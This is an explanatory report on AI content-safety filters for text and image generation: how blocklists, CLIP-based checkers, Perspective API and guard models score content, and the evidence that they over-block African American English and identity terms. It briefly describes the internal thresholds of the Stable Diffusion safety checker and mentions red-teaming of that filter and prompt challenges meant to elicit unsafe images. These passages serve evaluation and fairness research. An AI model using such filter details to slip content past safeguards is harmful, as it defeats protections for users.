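# Safety filters that misfire across cultures in image and text generation

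## How safety filters work and how their errors are counted

Companies that offer AI systems for text and images usually add safety filters. A safety filter is a classifier, a program that sorts items into classes, and it blocks, flags or alters content it classifies as harmful, such as nudity, violence, hate speech or encouragement of self-harm. Filters can mistake harmless content for harmful content and can also miss harmful content. In an example from Jigsaw, a unit of Google, a naively trained model gave the sentence "The Gay and Lesbian Film Festival starts today" a toxicity score of 0.82 out of 1. Qu, Shen and colleagues (2024) tested eight image classifiers in *UnsafeBench* and found that even the best, OpenAI's GPT-4V, missed some neo-Nazi symbols in tattoos.

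Blocking the festival notice would be over-blocking, which means blocking content that is harmless under the stated policy. Letting the tattoo through is under-blocking, which means passing content that the policy counts as harmful. Both definitions depend on the policy, so two people who agree about what a filter did can still disagree about whether it made a mistake if they would have written different policies.

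### Where a filter can sit

Developers can filter training data before training a model. According to Qu and colleagues, LAION, the organisation behind two very large public collections of captioned images, runs two classifiers over its collections to report unsafe pictures. Developers of text models also filter their data, and Google and DeepMind have reported dropping text that a toxicity classifier flagged. When a filter wrongly removes an item at this stage, the model never learns from it, but users don't see a refusal.

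A prompt filter checks a user's request and can block it before the system uses any computation to generate an image, but it can judge the request only by its words.

Some filters work inside the generation process. Diffusion image generators start from random noise and remove it in steps, each guided by the prompt. *Disciplined Diffusion* (Zhang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) describes a filter that first compares the prompt with stored sets of harmful and harmless prompts. If the prompt is close to a harmful concept, the filter looks for the region of the image whose removal would most reduce the resemblance to that concept, and alters only that region. Zhang and colleagues propose this partly to help people whom ordinary filters wrongly refuse. But when this filter raises a false alarm, the user gets an edited picture instead of a refusal and may never learn that a filter acted.

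The last place a filter can act is on the finished output. A classifier examines the image or text, and the system withholds it if the check fails, often by showing a black image. Many services combine several of these filters, which can make different errors. Kim and Choi (2026), in *Not Safe for All*, found that text filters erred in opposite directions on prompts in English dialects, with uneven effects on later guardrails.

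### From word lists to guard models

The simplest filter is a word blocklist, which blocks any text containing a word the operator has forbidden. A blocklist can also filter images if another model captions them first. *A Framework for Portrait Stylization with Skin-Tone Awareness and Nudity Identification* (Kim, Kim and Nam, 2024) describes this method for a service that turns users' photographs into comic-style portraits. A model captioned each photograph, and the program searched the caption for more than 100 words such as "naked" and "nude". On a set of 12,252 photographs of people, 99.7% of the images the list caught showed nudity, but it caught only 58.2% of the nude images. A blocklist misses anything the operator didn't think to include. It also treats a slur the same way whether the writer is insulting someone or complaining about the insult. Kim and colleagues point out that an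 operator can keep different lists for different countries, which is useful because a bikini photograph, for example, is explicit in some cultures and ordinary in others.

Trained text classifiers learn from examples instead of using the list. People label many comments as toxic or not toxic, and a neural network adjusts its weights until its outputs come close to the labels. The network then gives any new text a score between 0 and 1. Rieder and Skop (2021), in *The fabrics of machine moderation*, call this a form of statistical "if-then", in which the presence of certain words or combinations of words adds to the score. A classifier could wrongly flag the festival notice if most of the training examples containing the word "gay" were abusive, because the word alone would then raise the score.

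Image classifiers usually begin by turning the picture into an embedding, a long list of numbers that marks a point in a space of hundreds of dimensions. CLIP, a model from OpenAI, produces embeddings for pictures and for text in the same space, because its developers trained it to match images with their captions. A photograph of a dog therefore lands near the phrase "a photo of a dog". Cosine similarity measures how near two embeddings *u* and *v* are:

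cos(*u*, *v*) = (*u* · *v*) / (‖*u*‖ ‖*v*‖)

The top of the fraction multiplies the two lists entry by entry and adds the products, and dividing by the bottom removes the effect of the vectors' lengths. The result is 1 when the two embeddings point the same way and 0 when they are at right angles, which in practice means they are mostly unrelated.

The filter that came with Stable Diffusion, an openly available image generator, works in this way. Its makers did not document it, but outsiders could read its code, and *Red-Teaming the Stable Diffusion Safety Filter* (2022) lays out the steps:

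1. The program computes the CLIP embedding of the finished image.
2. It calculates the cosine similarity between that embedding and each of 17 stored embeddings, which stand for unsafe concepts.
3. Each concept has its own threshold. If the similarity to any one concept exceeds that concept's threshold, the program discards the image.

The code in Hugging Face's *safety checker* also holds three embeddings for "special care" concepts. When an image lies close to one of these, the program lowers the thresholds for the other 17, which makes the filter stricter. The developers released the embeddings as numbers, without the words behind them, so readers cannot learn from the code alone what the filter counts as unsafe. Boykis (2022) pointed out how much of this rests on human judgement. Somebody sets the filter's strength by hand, and according to a comment in the code, a stronger setting comes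 "at the cost of increasing the possibility of filtering benign images".

LAION's NSFW ("not safe for work") filter instead feeds the image's CLIP embedding into a small trained classifier. NudeNet, a widely used nudity detector, is trained on labelled images and does not use CLIP. Many prompt filters use the same method as Stable Diffusion's filter. They compare the prompt's embedding with those of stored unsafe prompts and block the request if any similarity passes a threshold.

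The newest type of filter, the guard model, is a language model that takes an item and a written list of harm categories and returns a verdict. Meta's Llama Guard and Google's ShieldGemma do this for text. Qu and colleagues turned general vision-language models into image filters using three versions of an instruction. The first asked only whether the image was safe or unsafe, the second added definitions of the categories, and the third also told the model to forget its own definition of unsafe. The models sometimes answered in long sentences, so the researchers trained a second model to sort the answers into safe, unsafe and uncertain. The operator of a guard model can change its policy by editing a paragraph, so whoever writes that paragraph decides what counts as harm.

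### Thresholds and the two error rates

AWS's *Score definitions*, part of the documentation for Amazon's guardrail service, states that a score doesn't block anything by itself. Somebody has to choose a threshold, the score above which the filter acts. Coral Project's *Toxic Comments*, the manual for a commenting tool that news sites use, gives a default of 0.8. Above that, the tool warns the commenter and offers a chance to rewrite. If the revised comment still scores too high, the tool holds it for a human moderator. The festival notice scored 0.82, so it would have ended up in that queue.

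To count errors, a tester needs items that people have already labelled as harmful or harmless. Take an invented test of 1,000 prompts:

| | Harmful | Harmless | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blocked | 80 | 45 | 125 |
| Let through | 20 | 855 | 875 |
| Total | 100 | 900 | 1,000 |

Recall, also called the true positive rate, is the share of harmful items that the filter blocks. If it blocks 80 of 100 harmful items, its recall is 80%. The false positive rate is the share of harmless items that the filter blocks. If it blocks 45 of 900 harmless items, its false positive rate is 5%. Lowering the threshold can only block more items, so each rate either rises or stays the same. In small samples, the choice of threshold can change the results a great deal. Vidgen, Staton and colleagues (2020), in *Recalibrating classifiers for interpretable abusive content detection*, counted the toxic tweets sent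 to one British parliamentary candidate, Ivan Lewis, and found two at a threshold of 0.8 and ten at 0.7.

Stacking filters blocks more harmless items. If two filters each have a false positive rate of 5% and err independently, together they block 9.75% of harmless items.

Many papers report precision instead of the false positive rate, though the latter is more useful for judging how often a filter stops innocent people. Precision is the share of blocked items that are harmful (80 of 125 in the table, or 64%), and it depends heavily on how much harmful material the tester included. In the nudity test by Kim and colleagues, the Stable Diffusion filter had a precision of 91.4%, a recall of 75.8% and an accuracy of 75.6% on their photographs. Those figures imply that about 78% of the test images showed nudity and that the filter blocked roughly a quarter of the ordinary photographs. If the same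 filter had the same two error rates on a service where 1% of images showed nudity, its precision would fall to about 3%, so about 97 of every 100 blocked images would be harmless.

An overall error rate can hide large differences between groups. If 100 of the 900 harmless prompts in the table are in a dialect, and 25 of the 45 wrongly blocked prompts are among them, the false positive rate is 25% for dialect prompts and 2.5% for the rest, although the overall rate is 5%. Error-rate parity requires the false positive rate, the recall or both to be equal across groups, and meeting this requirement for one rate can worsen another.

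Filters' accuracy also varies by category of harm. Qu and colleagues report the F1 score, which combines precision and recall into one number between 0 and 1. Averaged over their classifiers, it was close to 0.8 for sexual and shocking images but below 0.6 for hate, harassment and self-harm. The researchers who labelled the images agreed with each other only moderately (0.47 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect), so some of the "errors" must be cases that people would dispute.

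### The people an error falls on

Researchers who report that a filter is unfair to a group may mean any of three things by "group".

They may mean the people who write the comment or type the prompt. A filter that blocks harmless sentences in African American English, the variety of English associated with many Black Americans, burdens people who write in that variety, whatever their topic.

They may mean the people spoken about. A journalist of any orientation could have written the film festival notice, but the error still makes it harder to mention gay and lesbian people. A filter that misses an attack on them leaves them exposed to it.

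The group affected by a filter's errors may also be the people pictured. If a nudity filter wrongly classifies swimwear as nudity, the error harms the person in the photograph and anyone who wants to generate or share a picture of someone dressed like that.

One person can belong to all three groups, as when a Black woman posts her own photograph with her own caption, but a test generally measures only one at a time. Swapping "gay" for "tall" in a fixed sentence tests how a filter treats people who are spoken about, but doesn't measure how it treats dialect. Rewriting a prompt in another dialect changes the apparent speaker while keeping the subject the same. A filter could do well on one of these tests and badly on the other, so a finding of "no bias" should name the group tested.

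### Perspective API

Much of the evidence on text filters concerns a single product, Perspective API, which Google and Jigsaw launched in 2017. Google's launch post, *When computers learn to swear*, presented it as help for publishers who could not afford to sort through millions of comments, many of whom had closed their comment sections. A website sent text to Perspective through the API, an interface that lets other programs use a service, and got back scores.

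Jigsaw's *Using Machine Learning to Reduce Toxicity Online* counts a comment as toxic if it is rude, disrespectful or unreasonable and would probably make someone leave the conversation. Jigsaw's service also scored severe toxicity, insults, profanity, identity attacks, threats and sexually explicit language. It covered 18 languages, but similar content could get very different scores in, for example, English, Hindi and German. It scored each text without the surrounding conversation or any information about the speaker. Rieder and Skop report that Jigsaw advised against fully automated moderation because such models always make some mistakes. However, each website decided how to use the scores.

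Jigsaw described the score as the likelihood that a reader would perceive the comment as toxic. It is tempting to read 0.7 as "70% of comments like this are toxic". That reading fails in real traffic, because Jigsaw normalised the scores against a data set in which half the comments were toxic, as Hartmann, Tonneau and colleagues (2026), in *Bye Bye PERSPECTIVE API*, explain. Assume for the sake of argument that a score *s* is exactly right on that balanced set. If the toxic share of real comments is *π*, and toxic and harmless comments otherwise look the same as in the balanced set, Bayes' rule gives the probability that a comment with score *s* is toxic:

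*P* = *sπ* / (*sπ* + (1 − *s*)(1 − *π*))

With *s* = 0.7 and *π* = 0.1, this comes to 0.07 / (0.07 + 0.27), or about 0.21.

Vidgen and colleagues measured the gap directly. They drew 1,000 tweets from 8.93 million that mentioned or replied to candidates in the 2017 British election, taking 50 from each 0.05-wide band of Perspective's scale, and had five trained annotators label each one. A tweet that scored about 0.7 had a probability of about 0.2 of being toxic. This result is close to the worked example partly by luck, since the toxic share of those tweets is unknown and the annotators disagreed widely, with one calling 12 of the 1,000 tweets toxic and another 103. Perspective still ranked the tweets well, scoring a randomly chosen toxic tweet above a randomly chosen harmless one about 90% of the time. The score was therefore useful for deciding which tweets a moderator should look at first,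 but it was a poor guide to how much abuse there was.

Jigsaw (2021) announced that Perspective was processing 500 million requests a day. Hartmann and colleagues found 241 papers that used or studied it. Of these, 83 tested Perspective itself, 61 used it to evaluate language models, 50 used it to measure online discussion, 29 used it to filter training data, and 18 were critiques. Jigsaw also retrained the model without assigning version numbers. When other researchers rescored a well-known set of prompts with a later version, 49% fewer counted as toxic. Two studies that both cite "Perspective" may therefore have used quite different filters.

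This heavy use skews the evidence, because Perspective's faults have been measured better than those of other filters. Jigsaw also published its definitions, some of its data and its own tests for bias, which closed competitors mostly did not. Hartmann and colleagues caution that the volume of criticism does not mean that Perspective is worse than tools that nobody can inspect. Newer filters need their own tests to show how far they share its faults.

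Perspective will soon be unavailable for those tests. Jigsaw's *Sunset Announcement and Transition Period* gives 31 December 2026 as the last day of service and cites lower demand for a standalone tool. Hartmann and colleagues have released Perspective's scores for 5.9 million snippets from 77 data sets, so later researchers can compare a new filter with Perspective on those texts, but they will not be able to use Perspective to score new ones.

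## How annotators' judgements enter the filters

Text classifiers such as Perspective tend to learn the habits and misreadings of the annotators who label their training examples. Much of the evidence that this harms people who write in African American English goes back to two papers from 2019. The classifiers in those papers are long out of date, but *Harm Is Behavioural, Moderation Is Lexical* (Sabadin, Harding and Kingston, 2026) still relies on the 2019 papers for its account of dialect bias.

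### Two studies of dialect from 2019

Sap, Card and colleagues (2019), in *The Risk of Racial Bias in Hate Speech Detection*, started from two widely used collections of tweets. Crowd workers had labelled about 25,000 tweets in the first as hate speech, offensive language or neither, and other crowd workers had labelled about 100,000 in the second as hateful, abusive, spam or none.

Neither collection recorded the writers' race or dialect, so the researchers inferred dialect from vocabulary. They used a model another team had built in 2016 from about 60 million tweets with location data. That team matched tweets to census figures for the neighbourhoods they came from and identified which words were associated with which racial or ethnic make-up. The model estimates how likely a new tweet is to be in African American English, in "white-aligned" English, or in language associated with Hispanic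 or Asian neighbourhoods.

The more a tweet looked like African American English, the more likely annotators were to label it offensive (a correlation of 0.42 in the first collection) or abusive (0.35 in the second). The correlations with the hate labels were much weaker, at −0.06 and 0.14.

Sap and colleagues then trained a classifier on each collection and tested it on tweets they had held back. The first classifier's false positive rate for the offensive class was 46.3% on African American English and 9.0% on white-aligned English. For the second classifier's abusive class, the rates were 26.0% and 4.5%. The second classifier's rates are safer to quote. In the first collection, about a quarter of the tweets outside the offensive class were labelled hate speech, so some of the first classifier's "false positives" may be hateful tweets that it put in a milder class.

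The first classifier's overall accuracy hid its high false positive rate on tweets in African American English. It classified 94.3% of these tweets correctly, compared with 87.5% of white-aligned ones, so by that measure it served the dialect's users better. Its accuracy and false positive rate could both be high only because annotators had labelled at least 87% of the African American English tweets in the test data offensive. The dataset's creators had collected tweets by searching for terms from a hate speech lexicon, which brought in many African American English tweets containing those terms.

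The researchers also ran an experiment on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a site where people do small paid tasks. Workers judged 1,351 tweets, with five judgements per tweet in each of three conditions: they saw only the tweet, the tweet and its inferred dialect, or the tweet and its author's likely race. For tweets in African American English, workers said the tweet could offend someone in 42.5% of answers when they saw only the tweet, 33.1% when they also saw the dialect, and 30.1% when they also saw the likely race. They said the tweet offended them personally in 26.9%, 23.2% and 18.0% of answers, respectively, and only the drop in the race condition was statistically significant.

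The experiment shows that labels depend on what annotators know about the author, but it is weaker evidence about which labels are right. Workers also read in the added instructions that certain words and endings are harmless in African American English, which is close to being given the answer. Sap and colleagues also acknowledge that people may have adjusted their answers to avoid seeming prejudiced.

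Davidson, Bhattacharya and Weber (2019), in *Racial Bias in Hate Speech and Abusive Language Detection Datasets*, trained a simple word-based classifier on each of five Twitter collections. They ran the classifiers on 1.1 million tweets from users who wrote mostly in "black-aligned" language and 14.5 million from users who wrote mostly in "white-aligned" language. The table gives the share of tweets that each classifier put in its main negative class.

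| Who labelled the training tweets | Class | Black-aligned | White-aligned |
|---|---|---|---|
| Researchers | Sexism | 8.3% | 4.8% |
| Feminist and anti-racism activists | Sexism | 2.3% | 1.2% |
| Crowd workers in the US | Offensive | 17.3% | 6.5% |
| Researchers (another team) | Harassment | 3.2% | 2.3% |
| Crowd workers, 48% of them in Venezuela | Abusive | 17.8% | 8.0% |

The activists' labels produced a gap of nearly two to one, so the annotators' commitment to anti-racism did not prevent the problem. However, the two papers' findings are not fully independent, because both papers used the same model to infer dialect and the two collections that Sap and colleagues studied are among the other paper's five.

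### Whether the gap is bias

A higher flag rate for one group's tweets is bias only if those tweets are no more harmful than other people's. Neither team could check this. Sap and colleagues say in a footnote that they assumed it, and Davidson and colleagues acknowledge that they had no reliable labels for abuse or race in the tweets they compared.

Davidson and colleagues compared black-aligned and white-aligned tweets that contained the same word. Most gaps between the groups shrank, and a few reversed. One of the words was a racial slur in the reclaimed spelling that many Black speakers use innocuously. The classifier trained on the US crowd workers' labels classified 57.8% of black-aligned tweets with this word as hate speech, against 64.5% of white-aligned ones. But it flagged more than 99% of each group's tweets with the word as either hate speech or offensive. Black-aligned users were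 affected more because the word was fifteen times as common in their tweets.

Many of these flags would be correct on a site that bans all strong language, but most would be false positives on one that bans only attacks on people.

Davidson and colleagues cite an estimate that between 0.1% and 3% of tweets are abusive, depending on the kind of abuse. This puts a rough limit on how much of the gap real abuse could explain. Even if 3% of black-aligned tweets and no white-aligned tweets were abusive, the classifier in the last row of the table would be wrong about at least 14.8 of every 100 black-aligned tweets and 8 of every 100 white-aligned ones. Abuse could account for the whole gap only if nearly 10% of black-aligned tweets were abusive. The estimate is for Twitter as a whole and not for each dialect, so this is not proof, but it makes it hard to believe that the classifier was simply finding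 more abuse.

Inferred dialect is also a poor stand-in for race, because many African Americans write in the dialect only sometimes or never, and other people use it too. Sap and colleagues had a second test set of 5.4 million tweets from 4,132 people who had reported their race in a survey. The model's dialect estimate correlated with self-reported race at only 0.21. The first classifier gave the offensive class an average probability of 20.0% for African American authors and 13.5% for white authors, a ratio of about 1.5. When the researchers sorted tweets by inferred dialect instead, the figures were 38.7% and 18.5%, a ratio of about 2.1. Later papers repeat the claim that classifiers flag people "twice as often", but that figure applies to tweets in the inferred dialect, and the better figure from this study for Black authors in general is about 1.5 times.

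Even the figure for dialect may be too high. If the words that mark a tweet as African American English are also the words that annotators dislike, the dialect model will pick out the same tweets that the classifiers flag. Davidson and colleagues raise this possibility themselves.

Later work has mostly confirmed the pattern and adds evidence about its cause. Xia, Field and Tsvetkov (2020), in *Demoting Racial Bias in Hate Speech Detection*, also describe a high correlation between toxicity labels and signs of the dialect. Harris, Halevy and colleagues (2022), in *Exploring the Role of Grammar and Word Choice in Bias*, found that removing profanity cut the share of samples classified as hateful, abusive or offensive by roughly 20 to 30%, while grammar made little difference. Bose, Pandey and Fund, in *[Re] Exploring the Role of Grammar and Word Choice in Bias*, broadly reproduced the effect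 of swear words, but its size depended on which words replaced them.

Profanity is only part of the explanation. In *A Comprehensive View of the Biases of Toxicity and Sentiment Analysis Methods*, Resende (2024) compared six methods on text from YouTube, Twitter and spoken interviews. Most of the methods still showed bias against African American English expressions after controls for grammar, wording and meaning. Paired prompts, which other researchers have used on image generators, address the question of equal harm more directly because they keep the meaning fixed.

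### Annotators' beliefs and identities

In *Annotators with Attitudes*, Sap, Swayamdipta and colleagues (2021) found no significant difference between Black and white annotators in how offensive they rated posts in African American English. They had expected white annotators who don't know the dialect to rate these posts as more offensive. They asked 641 people in the United States, 13% of them Black and 85% white, to rate 15 posts: five that were anti-Black, five in African American English without swearing, and five that were merely vulgar.

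Beliefs mattered more than race, chiefly for the anti-Black posts. The researchers measured racist beliefs with a standard questionnaire, which asks, for example, whether discrimination is still a problem. The higher annotators scored, the less racist they found the anti-Black posts, with a correlation of −0.57. High scorers also rated the posts in African American English as more racist, but that correlation was only 0.09. Squaring the correlations shows that beliefs account for about a third of the variation in ratings of the anti-Black posts, but less than 1% for the posts in African American English. The paper's abstract reports both findings in one sentence, as do Sabadin and colleagues, which makes the second sound much better supported than it is.

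A second study in the same paper was closer to ordinary labelling work. Its 173 annotators rated 571 posts, and each post went to two white conservatives, two white liberals and two Black annotators. Here conservatives did rate posts in African American English as somewhat more offensive, though many of these posts also contained swearing or slurs.

The researchers used the same 571 posts to test which annotators' ratings Perspective's scores most resembled. On anti-Black posts, its scores correlated at 0.29 with the racism ratings of annotators who scored high on racist beliefs and at 0.17 with the ratings of those who scored low. The difference narrowly missed the usual threshold for statistical significance (*p* = 0.056), and the researchers call this part of their work a pilot, so the result is only suggestive.

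Other studies compare annotators who belong to the group a post targets with annotators who don't. *Is Your Toxicity My Toxicity?* (2022) did this with pools of African American and LGBTQ raters and reported that raters' identity was related to their ratings. *ModelCitizens* (2025) found that outsiders rated content about Black people, LGBTQ+ people and women as more toxic than members of those groups did, but rated content about Asian people as less toxic. A developer who hired more annotators from the targeted groups should therefore expect fewer flags on some subjects and more on others.

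### Raters of generated images

Nearly all of this research concerns text. In *Whose View of Safety?*, Rastogi, Teh and colleagues (2025) extended it to generated images with a data set called DIVE. They recruited 637 raters in 30 groups, one for each combination of two genders, three age bands and five ethnic categories. The raters judged 1,000 images, each shown with its prompt, from a public challenge to find harmless-looking prompts that yield unsafe images. Each pair received 20 to 30 or more ratings on a five-point scale of harm.

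The largest gap was between Black and white raters. The probability that a Black rater gave the higher harm score was 0.57, where 0.5 would mean no difference. On a scale from 0 to 4, Black raters averaged 1.20 and white raters 0.77. The probability was 0.55 for women against men and 0.503 for the youngest raters against the oldest, which is almost no difference. When the researchers asked how harmful *other* people would find the image, the probability fell to 0.53 for race and 0.52 for gender. The groups apparently differ less in what they think others will object to than in what bothers them.

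Even the largest gap is small compared with the disagreement among individuals. Overall agreement, corrected for chance, was only 0.24. Of the groups defined by age and ethnicity, Black raters aged 18 to 27 agreed with each other most, but their agreement was still only 0.33, so one Black rater on a panel cannot represent Black raters generally. *The Ecological Fallacy in Annotation* (2023) likewise argues that demographic categories do not fully explain differences in labelling.

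Differences between groups of raters can still change whether an image gets flagged. Rastogi and colleagues simulated panels of five raters, a common size in safety evaluations, and averaged their scores. Of the 450 images chosen for bias or stereotypes, all-South Asian, all-Latinx and all-Black panels each flagged between 24 and 28 that panels of everyone else tended to pass.

The researchers also compared the diverse raters with two guard models for images, LlavaGuard and ShieldGemma, and with annotators trained in a safety policy. All three missed many of the biased images that the raters found harmful. They agreed that an image was unsafe in only 88 of the 1,000 cases, and 16 of those involved bias.

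These figures probably exaggerate ordinary disagreement, because the researchers deliberately favoured images on which earlier raters had split. They also didn't know the demographics of the policy-trained annotators, so they couldn't tell whether training or background explained the difference. A more serious limit for questions about culture is that every rater lived in the United States or Britain and spoke fluent English. The "East Asian" category also included people from the Middle East. DIVE shows that ethnicity matters within two Western countries, but it has no data on how raters in Lagos or Jakarta would judge the same pictures.

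### What a majority vote discards

Developers usually reduce several annotators' judgements to one label before training, often by majority vote. The label is the same whether the vote was five to nothing or three to two, and it doesn't record who dissented or why. Some researchers drop ties, as Sap and colleagues did in 2019, which removes some of the most contested items from the training data.

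An invented case shows what this does to a minority. Suppose a group makes up 20% of the annotators. A post insults the group in a way that 80% of its members recognise but only 20% of other annotators do. The chance that a randomly chosen annotator objects is

*p* = 0.2 × 0.8 + 0.8 × 0.2 = 0.32

With five annotators, the chance that at least three object is

10*p*³(1 − *p*)² + 5*p*⁴(1 − *p*) + *p*⁵ ≈ 0.19

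So the post gets the label "harmless" about 81% of the time, and a filter trained on such labels learns to let similar posts through. The same calculation applies to a friendly greeting that outsiders misread as an insult. If 80% of outsiders and 20% of the group object to it, it gets the label "offensive" 81% of the time. Hiring more annotators from the same pool makes these errors more likely, because a larger panel reproduces the majority view more reliably.

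Annotator pools can be lopsided. *Ground-Truth, Whose Truth?* (2021) reports that about 80% of the annotators of one well-known collection identified as white. In that collection, 17.4% of Black annotators disagreed with the final label at least once, compared with 12% of white annotators. This comparison would need adjusting if the two groups labelled different numbers of posts. In a second collection, a single annotator contributed to about 28% of the final labels.

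*Handling Bias in Toxic Speech Detection* (2022), a survey of the field, objects that majority labels don't capture how widely people's understanding of toxicity varies. In their 2021 paper, Sap and colleagues suggest training models to predict the spread of opinion instead. That would keep the information, but a filter still has to block or allow each item, so someone must decide how much dissent is enough to change the decision and whose dissent counts. The annotators who saw little racism in the anti-Black posts were also dissenters. Blocking whatever any group found offensive would catch more of the insults that only their targets recognise, but it would also catch much ordinary swearing, which annotators with traditional values rated as more offensive than others did.

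## Identity words that trigger toxicity filters

Words that name a social group, such as "gay", "Muslim" or "Black", often appear in abuse aimed at that group. A classifier can therefore learn to associate these identity terms with toxicity, even when annotators have judged every comment fairly, and give a high score to a harmless notice about a gay and lesbian film festival.

### The template test

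To look for this error, testers write a sentence with a gap, fill the gap with different identity terms and compare the scores. Write *f* for the classifier's score and *t*(*a*) for template *t* filled with term *a*. The test examines the difference

*f*(*t*(*a*)) − *f*(*t*(*b*))

which should be close to zero if swapping the terms makes the sentence no more or less toxic. Garg, Limtiaco and colleagues (2019), in *Counterfactual Fairness in Text Classification through Robustness*, report that toxicity classifiers rated "Some people are gay" toxic and "Some people are straight" non-toxic. Only one word differs, so the gap can't come from the tone or the grammar. Nor does the tester have to guess anyone's dialect, as the researchers in the 2019 Twitter studies did.

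Swapping words other than identity terms also changes the toxicity score. *Perturbation Sensitivity Analysis to Detect Unintended Model Biases* (2019) gives an example in which "I hate" followed by a celebrity's name scored 0.90 for Justin Timberlake, 0.80 for Katy Perry, 0.74 for Taylor Swift and 0.69 for Rihanna. A gap of 0.2 between two identity terms in one sentence is therefore weak evidence of bias on its own. Testers need many templates to see whether the same terms score high each time.

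The best-known template set comes from Jigsaw's *Measuring and Mitigating Unintended Bias in Text Classification* (Dixon, Li and colleagues, 2017), which put about 50 identity terms into templates to produce 77,000 sentences, half of them toxic. The templates include the harmless "I am a [term] person, ask me anything" and the toxic "I hate all [term]". The set needs both kinds because a classifier that gave every sentence a low score would do perfectly on the harmless ones.

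An ordinary test set would not have revealed the problem. *Incorporating Priors with Feature Attribution on Text Classification* (2019) points out that the original test comments have the same skew as the training comments. If "gay" appears mostly in toxic comments in both sets, a classifier that treats the word as a sign of toxicity will look accurate.

### How word counts raise a score

The classifier that Dixon and colleagues set out to correct had learned from 127,820 comments on Wikipedia's talk pages, where editors discuss articles. The word "gay" appeared in 3% of the toxic comments but only 0.5% of all comments. About 9.7% of the training comments were toxic. Bayes' rule then gives the share of comments containing "gay" that were toxic:

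*P*(toxic | "gay") = *P*("gay" | toxic) × *P*(toxic) / *P*("gay") = 0.03 × 0.097 / 0.005 ≈ 0.58

The last column of the table gives the results of the same calculation for other terms. The published frequencies are rounded, so the results for rare words are rough.

| Term | Share of toxic comments containing it | Share of all comments containing it | Implied toxic share of comments with the term |
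|---|---|---|---|
| gay | 3% | 0.5% | 58% |
| queer | 0.30% | 0.06% | 49% |
| homosexual | 0.80% | 0.20% | 39% |
| lesbian | 0.10% | 0.04% | 24% |
| muslim | 0.20% | 0.10% | 19% |
| white | 0.90% | 0.70% | 12% |
| heterosexual | 0.02% | 0.03% | 6% |

These figures also imply that "gay" was about 13 times as common in toxic comments as in harmless ones, and "lesbian" about 3 times. A very simple classifier could multiply such ratios. It would start from the odds that any comment is toxic, 0.097 / 0.903 or about 0.107, and for a text containing both words it would compute

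0.107 × 13 × 3 ≈ 4.2

Odds of 4.2 to 1 equal a probability of about 0.81, close to the 0.82 that Jigsaw's model gave the film festival notice. The match is a coincidence, since Jigsaw's neural network did not multiply ratios and words such as "festival" should have lowered the score. Still, the word counts alone are enough to produce a score that high.

A neural network can use context, so in principle it could learn that "I am a gay man" is harmless. Dixon and colleagues argue that the model had too few examples to do so. By the figures above, only about 640 training comments contained "gay", and some 370 of those were toxic. Toxic comments also tended to be short, so a short, harmless sentence containing "gay" shared two features with toxic comments.

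### Adding harmless text

Dixon and colleagues added harmless text containing the over-represented terms and left the existing comments unchanged. For each term, they added enough text in each band of comment length to bring the term's toxic share down to that of the whole collection. They took the text from Wikipedia articles, which they assumed to be harmless. They checked this by labelling 1,000 samples and found that 99.5% were harmless.

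The correction added 4,620 samples, under 4% of the original collection. Lowering the toxic share for "gay" from 58% to 9.7% would alone take about 3,200 samples, so most of the new text was probably added to correct for that word.

The team trained the original model, the corrected model and a control ten times each. The control received 4,620 random samples from Wikipedia articles, to check that any gain didn't come simply from having more data. To measure how unevenly a model treated the terms, they chose a threshold and computed the false positive equality difference:

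Σ |FPR − FPR*ₜ*|

Here FPR is the false positive rate on all the templates, FPR*ₜ* is the rate for those containing term *t*, and the sum runs over the terms. The false negative version uses the share of toxic sentences that the model misses. AUC, the other measure in the table, is the probability that the model scores a random toxic text above a random harmless one.

| Measure | Original | Control | Corrected |
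|---|---|---|---|
| AUC on ordinary comments | 0.960 | 0.957 | 0.959 |
| AUC on templates | 0.952 | 0.946 | 0.960 |
| Equality difference, false positives | 74.1 | 77.7 | 52.9 |
| Equality difference, false negatives | 36.7 | 36.9 | 30.7 |

A sum over 50 terms can't exceed 50, so these totals presumably pool the ten training runs. If so, a term's false positive rate differed from the overall rate by an average of about 15 percentage points before the correction and about 11 after it. The correction required few resources, but it reduced the unevenness by less than a third.

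There is little sign that adding only harmless text taught the model to miss abuse. AUC on ordinary comments hardly changed, and the false negative rates became more even across identity terms. But the equality difference measures only how much those rates vary between terms, so it would not reveal a rise in missed abuse that affected every term equally.

Dixon and colleagues distinguish a biased score from an unfair result, because the harm depends on how a website uses the score. If moderators review every comment before publication and start with the highest scores, harmless comments containing "gay" might appear sooner than others.

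### Measures for each group

The equality differences depend on the chosen threshold. Dixon and colleagues also tried a measure that needs no threshold, but members of the same team later found it unreliable when groups differed in their share of toxic comments. Borkan, Dixon and colleagues (2019), in *Nuanced Metrics for Measuring Unintended Bias with Real Data for Text Classification*, proposed replacements that compare comments mentioning a group *g* with the "background", meaning all other comments.

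Let *T* and *H* be the scores of a random toxic and a random harmless comment from the background, and let *T_g* and *H_g* be the scores of a random toxic and a random harmless comment that mention the group. The three main measures are

Subgroup AUC = *P*(*T_g* > *H_g*)

BPSN AUC = *P*(*T* > *H_g*)

BNSP AUC = *P*(*T_g* > *H*)

Subgroup AUC measures how well the model separates abusive from harmless comments about a group. BPSN (background positive, subgroup negative) AUC falls when harmless comments about the group get higher toxicity scores than abusive comments that don't mention it, which leads to over-blocking. BNSP (background negative, subgroup positive) AUC falls when abusive comments about the group get lower scores than harmless comments that don't mention it, which leads to under-blocking.

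A model can pass all three tests and still score harmless comments about one group higher than other harmless comments. The negative average equality gap, ½ − *P*(*H* > *H_g*), measures this difference. It is 0 when the two sets of harmless comments score alike and 0.5 when every harmless comment about the group outscores every other harmless comment.

Borkan and colleagues applied these measures to the first and sixth versions of Perspective's toxicity model. Jigsaw had trained the sixth with the added-text correction. On templates, BPSN AUC rose from 0.43 to 0.91 for "homosexual", from 0.57 to 0.84 for "gay" and from 0.67 to 0.98 for "lesbian". In the first version, a harmless sentence with "homosexual" scored higher than a toxic sentence without the word more than half the time. BNSP AUC was 1.0 for all three terms in both versions, so the correction did not make the model rank abuse of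 these groups below harmless text.

The equality gap for "gay" fell only from 0.48 to 0.47. Even in the corrected version, a harmless sentence with "gay" scored as more toxic than a harmless sentence without it about 97% of the time. Whether that leads to over-blocking depends on where a website sets its threshold.

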